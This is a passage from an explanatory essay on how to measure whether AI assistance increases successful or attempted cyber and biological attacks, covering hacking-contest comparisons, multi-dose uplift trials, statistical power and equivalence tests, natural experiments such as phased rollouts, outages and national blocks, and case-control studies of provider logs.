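The dose of AI assistance also varied among the AI teams. Hack The Box describes them as having people involved in the agents' work, but 0ca solved no challenges manually. He started the agent, watched it, and prompted it to try something new when it stopped. His agent came fifth. Other teams may have relied much more on their own skill, but the comparison treats them all as having the same exposure.

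Among teams that tried at least one challenge, 87 of the 120 with AI (72.5%, though Hack The Box reports 73.3%) and 441 of the 958 without it (46%) solved at least one. The AI teams were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to solve something. Hack The Box got its headline figure of 3.2 by calculating the ratio of success rates for each challenge and then averaging the ratios.

That method can give difficult challenges a lot of influence. Suppose that 50% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard one. The two ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1. But the AI teams solve 27.5% of the challenges on average and the human teams 20.5%, a ratio of 1.3. Both calculations are correct, so a reader needs to know which one the company used.

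AI teams' advantage in solving challenges fell from 3.2 to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The maximum score limits this ratio, as it did in the biology trials, so the fall is not good evidence that AI helps skilled people less. The top 5% of active AI teams would also be only six teams. Mitchell presented the elite teams' 4.1-fold advantage partly as greater output, but in the company's own report it is a difference in speed, and it depends on those few teams. Mitchell also reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Because the company matched teams by rank, not by their skill before the contest, this does not show that agents slowed the AI teams down.

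Another contest illustrates how skill can determine the dose. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in the company's 2026 benchmark for business teams, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had an account for an AI agent, so only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th had one. AI use rose with performance, but the company says this association does not prove that the agents caused the better performance. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the teams that might have needed help mostly did not bring agents.

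Skill would exaggerate a gradient in this contest but would hide one among skilled attackers who need little help. A tester therefore can't assume in advance whether adjusting for skill will strengthen or weaken the gradient.

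## Designs that vary access independently of motive

Researchers can keep people's skill and motives from distorting the gradient by assigning the dose of AI assistance at random. When that is impossible, they can look for an event that changed people's access for reasons unrelated to their motives.

### A trial with several doses

To see how the effect changes with the level of AI access, researchers could randomly assign people to have no AI, a limited number of prompts, unlimited use of a chatbot, or an agent that does most of the work. METR's writer says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But each added group makes the others smaller unless researchers recruit more participants.

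*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a cancer diagnosis experiment with a similar design. Accuracy was 67.8% among people who had no AI help, 71.0% among those who had it only in training, 75.5% among those who had it only during the task, and 81.3% among those who had it for both. The group with the most help did best, but it isn't obvious that help in training is a smaller dose than help during the task. Similarly, an agent gives more help than a chatbot, but also a different kind. Researchers should therefore preregister the order of the doses and the curve they expect before collecting any data. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep these plans in restricted archives, because the plans could reveal dangerous methods.

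The researchers also need a model version that stays the same throughout the trial and a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. In cyber security, a private copy of a network can closely match a real one, but a biological substitute has to be harmless, so it may differ from the dangerous task in ways that matter. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar the two tasks are and checking that the safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in that performance.

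In one worked example, a safe substitute task and the dangerous task it stands in for have a similarity of 0.78, which a formula converts into an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. The formula's settings are only illustrative, and they would give a 68% chance even if the similarity were zero. To estimate realistic settings, researchers would need to measure uplift on dangerous tasks too, which the substitute was meant to avoid. They can validate a substitute against other safe tasks, but they must still judge whether the results apply to a real attack.

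After the trial, the researchers can test for a trend across all the groups. A common method, the Cochran–Armitage test, scores the doses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and checks whether the success rate rises with the score. The table shows three invented results with 100 people in each group.

| Pattern | No AI | Limited prompts | Unlimited chatbot | Agent | Trend test (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20 | 27 | 33 | 40 | 0.001 |
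| Threshold | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.002 |
| Saturating | 20 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 0.004 |

In the first row, no two neighbouring groups differ significantly, but the overall trend is clear. All three patterns pass the trend test, so passing it does not show that success rises steadily. Comparing only the first and last groups would give a p-value of 0.002 with half as many people. The middle groups are useful mainly for finding the shape of the curve, which requires further tests.

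Someone who predicts a threshold, for example, should also predict nearly the same results in the first three groups. In the second row those results are identical, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two of the groups runs from −11 to 11 percentage points, so a trial of this size could not establish that low doses have no effect.

The main analysis should compare people by the dose they were assigned, even if they used less. The researchers should also report the dose each group actually used, because a limit of 100 prompts means little if most people stop at 20. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study of 101 physicians in which the researchers counted messages to the AI and asked which other resources the physicians had used. An additional analysis classified an answer as AI-assisted if the physician had sent the assistant at least one message or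 reported using another AI. Such an analysis describes what people did, but it brings back the problem of choice, since physicians may have skipped the AI on cases they found easy.

Participants will also know how much AI they can use, and Paskov and colleagues warn that participants' expectations can affect the result. People with only a few prompts might feel disadvantaged and give up sooner. Researchers can still hide the dose from the people who grade the work.

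### Statistical power and claims of safety

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that makes a catastrophe possible would be worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, then recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. Past trials fall far short of this standard. Of the studies they list that compared separate groups and reported group sizes, none had more than 25 people in a group.

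If a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe. The researchers set limits on the effect beforehand, and the model passes only if the data rule out effects outside them. For safety, the upper limit matters most. The next table gives rough group sizes for a 95% chance of each result, assuming that 5% of people succeed without AI.

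| Smallest uplift of concern | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 80 | 160 |
| Twofold | 720 | 860 |

The choice of limit can determine the result of an equivalence test. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates had an upper bound of 2.62, so the trial would have passed a test with a limit of five and failed one with a limit of two. Vaccaro and colleagues use fivefold uplift as their example of a safety concern, but this seems too lenient for attacks that could kill very many people, since even a doubled chance of success would be serious.

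They also favour mild corrections when researchers test many outcomes, because strict ones can hide real risks, although mild corrections allow more false alarms. If there is no real effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level without any correction, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Naming one main outcome in advance reduces this problem without making a real effect harder to detect.

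### Why a trial cannot count attempts

People who intend harm won't volunteer for a trial, and researchers could not ethically give them a dangerous model if they did. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers must use proxies, such as students or professionals, whose motives and incentives differ from those of real attackers. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone with a grudge, but a real attacker may work less efficiently because he fears being caught. The uplift for real attackers could therefore be larger or smaller than the trial suggests.

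Even ideal proxies would not show whether AI leads more people to attempt attacks, because the researchers ask everyone in the trial to attempt the task. To study whether people attempt attacks on their own, researchers need changes in access to AI among the general public.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, outside events change who has access. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that phased product launches are an underused opportunity. Companies often stagger access already because they can't serve everyone at once, so studying a launch costs relatively little. The users also include the people researchers can't recruit. The table compares phased launches with other possible events.

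| Event | What varies | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Phased rollout | Some regions or users get a model earlier | Local crime and policing, and publicity around the launch |
| Outage | Users lose one company's models for a few hours | Users switch to other models, and the same fault may affect victims and defenders |
| National block | One country loses a service | Users evade the block, or a holiday changes their behaviour |
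| Change in safeguards | A model refuses requests that it used to answer | The company may release a new model or ban accounts at the same time |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately | Defenders get the model too, and other models may improve |
| Restricted access | Approved users get a stronger or less restricted model | The approved users differ from everyone else in skill and motive |

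The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool in phases, with the United States, Britain and Canada getting it 11 weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied this rollout in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the late group from the change in the early group over the same period. This removes the effect of any worldwide event that influences both groups equally.

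The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. Independent raters also judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. However, the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there was no sign that the better writing brought more success. A misuse study that graded only attackers' plans or code could likewise mistake better plans or code for more successful attacks.

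The number of people writing petitions is the closest equivalent to the number of attempts. A difference-in-differences comparison of this number would have been misleading because participation was already following different trends in Australia and the other countries before the launch. Corpus and colleagues instead compared participation with a forecast based on earlier data and found no significant change. A tester could easily have the same problem with attacks, because they can rise in one country and fall in another for many reasons.

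A company can learn more from a rollout by randomly choosing which users get access first. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course in which researchers randomly gave some students AI tools after the first midterm exam and others after the second. Random assignment is easier to justify when everyone eventually gets the tools, as they did here, but the comparison lasted only until the second group got access. Launching first to paying customers provides much weaker evidence, because determined users may be more willing to pay.

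Outages are usually too sudden for users to plan around. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 AI service incidents and studied people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of people releasing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Over that day and the next three, the total was about 15% below normal, which suggests that people postponed some of the work. Programs already running traded at almost exactly their usual rate.

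If hackers work in a similar way, an outage might delay new malware without interrupting attacks already under way. A tester who counted only attacks on the day of the outage could then miss a real dependence on AI, while counting only new malware from that day would overstate the lasting effect.

The eight-hour figure also depends on the assumption in Wu's model that each additional hour of disruption multiplies releases by the same factor. The model therefore implies a level of 0.82 after four hours, whether or not the data show that. Wu also couldn't observe whether people switched to another company's AI model.

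The timing of outages is not always random either. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, problems at cloud suppliers caused 27%, and these could also affect other services. Excess demand caused 19%. Researchers at Singapore Management University found that share trading was about 10% below average during ChatGPT outages, and checked news sources to make sure no other services had failed at the same times. A study of attacks would also need to check for simultaneous failures.

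National blocks last longer, but people can evade them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and three other countries. In the two working days after the block, less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce any output. Losing the chatbot seems to have helped them briefly, but the evidence covers only four working days before Easter. Other AI coding tools also remained available, and Italians' searches for software to get around the block rose sharply.

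Criminals may be better than most people at evading a block, so a block may reduce ordinary users' dose much more than attackers'. Researchers can check whether the effect reverses when access returns, since coincidence is less likely to explain two changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Code* (2025) treats the start and end of Italy's block as separate events and compares Italian developers with those in France or Portugal.

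A change in safeguards could isolate the effect of dangerous help more precisely, since the model's ordinary uses would stay the same. But companies may tighten safeguards because misuse has just risen. If misuse then falls back to its usual level on its own, the safeguards will look more effective than they were.

An open-weight release gives everyone access at once, so testers can't compare regions that get the model early with regions that get it later. They could instead compare attacks that the model helps with and attacks that it doesn't, if they can find any that it doesn't help with. The results would also come too late to reverse the release. A METR writer recommends regular trials after release only when developers can still tighten the safeguards, which they can't do for copies that people already have.

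Restricted access gives the highest dose to people who are unlikely to attack anyone. If a company gives its best hacking model only to vetted security professionals, a low attack rate among them would be weak evidence that the model is safe for the public. Comparing approved applicants who have access with approved applicants still waiting for it would be much fairer, provided that their place in the queue is unrelated to motive. Even then, the result would apply only to people who pass the vetting.

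*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) comes closer to measuring real misuse. It estimates that reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity jumped by 1.12 million a week when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, to about a quarter above the level implied by the earlier trend. But it compares only the periods before and after the release, with no region that lacked access and no measure of how much anyone used the model. Better reporting or an unrelated wave of attacks could have caused the increase. An immediate jump is also somewhat surprising, since criminals would need time to adopt a new tool.

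### An invented rollout

A comparison region would help rule out some of those explanations. Suppose a company launches a model in one region several months before launching it in another. Uptake, the share of people using AI, also rises in the late region because some people there use other AI products.

| Region | Rise in AI uptake | Monthly attempts before | Monthly attempts after | Change in attempts |
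|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 points | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Late | 10 points | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Difference | 30 points | – | – | +12 |

The estimate is the difference in the change in attempts, divided by the difference in the change in uptake:

extra monthly attempts per point of uptake = (15 − 3) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.4

Economists often use this ratio when a policy changes how many people receive something without giving it to everyone. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, show that it measures a causal effect only under strong assumptions. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026) summarises these as parallel trends, stable effects over time, and equal effects across groups.

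The parallel trends assumption is that attempts would have changed by the same amount in both regions if AI use had not changed. The assumption would fail if a criminal gang moved to the early region during the launch. Testers can check whether attempts followed similar trends in earlier months, but they can't rule out a new difference that begins with the launch.

The effect of existing AI use must also stay the same. If many people in the early region already used AI and a software update made it more useful for hacking, attempts could rise there without any new users. An analyst using the ratio would wrongly attribute that increase to the rise in uptake.

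Finally, each additional point of uptake must have the same effect in both regions. Suppose each point causes 0.3 extra attempts in the early region and none in the late one, and an unrelated trend adds three attempts in each region. The early region would then have 15 more attempts and the late region three more, as in the table, but the estimate of 0.4 would be higher than the true effect in either region.

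de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille offer two alternative methods that make no assumption about the treatment's effects, but these require uptake in the comparison region to stay constant. In the invented rollout it rises by 10 points, so neither method would work. A region where nobody's use of AI changes may be hard to find.

The launch must also affect attempts only through the use of AI, and investigators must find the same share of attempts in both regions. If news coverage of the launch leads victims in the early region to report more attacks, the estimate will be too high. If attackers in the early region target victims in the late one, counting attacks by the victim's location will assign them to the wrong region and make the estimate too low.

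Even if every assumption holds, one month of data on each side of the launch would be too little to detect the effect reliably. If attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 12 extra attempts runs from about −19 to 43. Testers would need about 14 months of data on each side for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and both regions might have the model long before then. Using more pairs of regions would reduce the number of months needed.

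Two regions also give only one slope, which can't show a curve. With many regions, testers could check whether larger increases in uptake lead to larger increases in attempts. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, quote Hill's argument for looking at the gradient, but they show that comparing doses requires what they call "strong" parallel trends. The regions must be ones that would have changed alike without AI and would also have responded alike to the same dose.

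That assumption would fail if regions with more motivated users both adopted AI faster and responded more strongly to it. Checking earlier trends can't reveal this, because no region had yet received the dose. Callaway and colleagues also find that the usual regression gives the most weight to doses near the average, so it could misrepresent the effect if only very high uptake increased attacks.

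### A case-control study of provider logs

Biological attempts are so rare that even a long rollout may produce too few to compare. A case-control study starts with attempts that investigators have found and compares the earlier AI use of the people who made them (the cases) with that of people who made no attempt (the controls).

The cases should come from police or victims' records, since cases a company found through its own logs would over-represent heavy users. For each case, researchers could choose several controls at random from accounts that were active on the day the attempt began. Choosing from accounts that are active now would miss people who have since stopped using the service. Because the logs contain only the company's users, the study can compare heavy use with light use but not with no use.

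Randomly chosen controls don't rule out differences in motive, so the researchers could add a second set of controls who had shown similar signs of harmful intent. A hypothetical study of 40 cases illustrates how much the choice of controls matters.

| Group | Heavy users | Light users | Cases' odds of heavy use ÷ this group's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases | 24 | 16 | – |
| 160 random controls | 40 | 120 | 4.5 |
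| 160 controls with similar earlier intent | 80 | 80 | 1.5 |

With random controls, AI use appears strongly associated with attempts. With the second set of controls, the odds ratio is only 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.0. Motive could explain most of the original association. The signs of intent must date from before the AI use being measured, or accounting for them may remove part of AI's effect.

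The researchers should measure the dose over the same period for each case and its controls, and end that period before the attempt began, so that they don't count help with an attack already under way. The start of an attempt is often uncertain, so they could repeat the analysis with periods ending one, three and six months earlier. If the association exists only in the final month, preparation for the attack is a likely explanation, but recent help may also be the most useful.

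A lottery would make this design much stronger. If a company had randomly given half its users early access, the researchers could count how many cases came from each half. If access had no effect, they would expect an even split, whatever the users' motives. They would have to count attempts equally well in both halves and stop counting when the second half got access.

Privacy is a serious obstacle because nearly all the controls will be innocent people. The company could calculate each person's dose and give the researchers only the totals, without names or conversations. An independent organisation could match police records to accounts, so that the company would not learn whom the police suspected and the police would not receive the controls' data. With only a few cases, even totals might identify someone, so the researchers might have to publish broad categories.

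The company would also have to keep some records from before anyone knew who would make an attempt. It could store monthly totals of use for every account and delete the conversations on its normal schedule. The totals would reveal much less about each person than the conversations would, but researchers could not use them to judge whether the answers had been useful.
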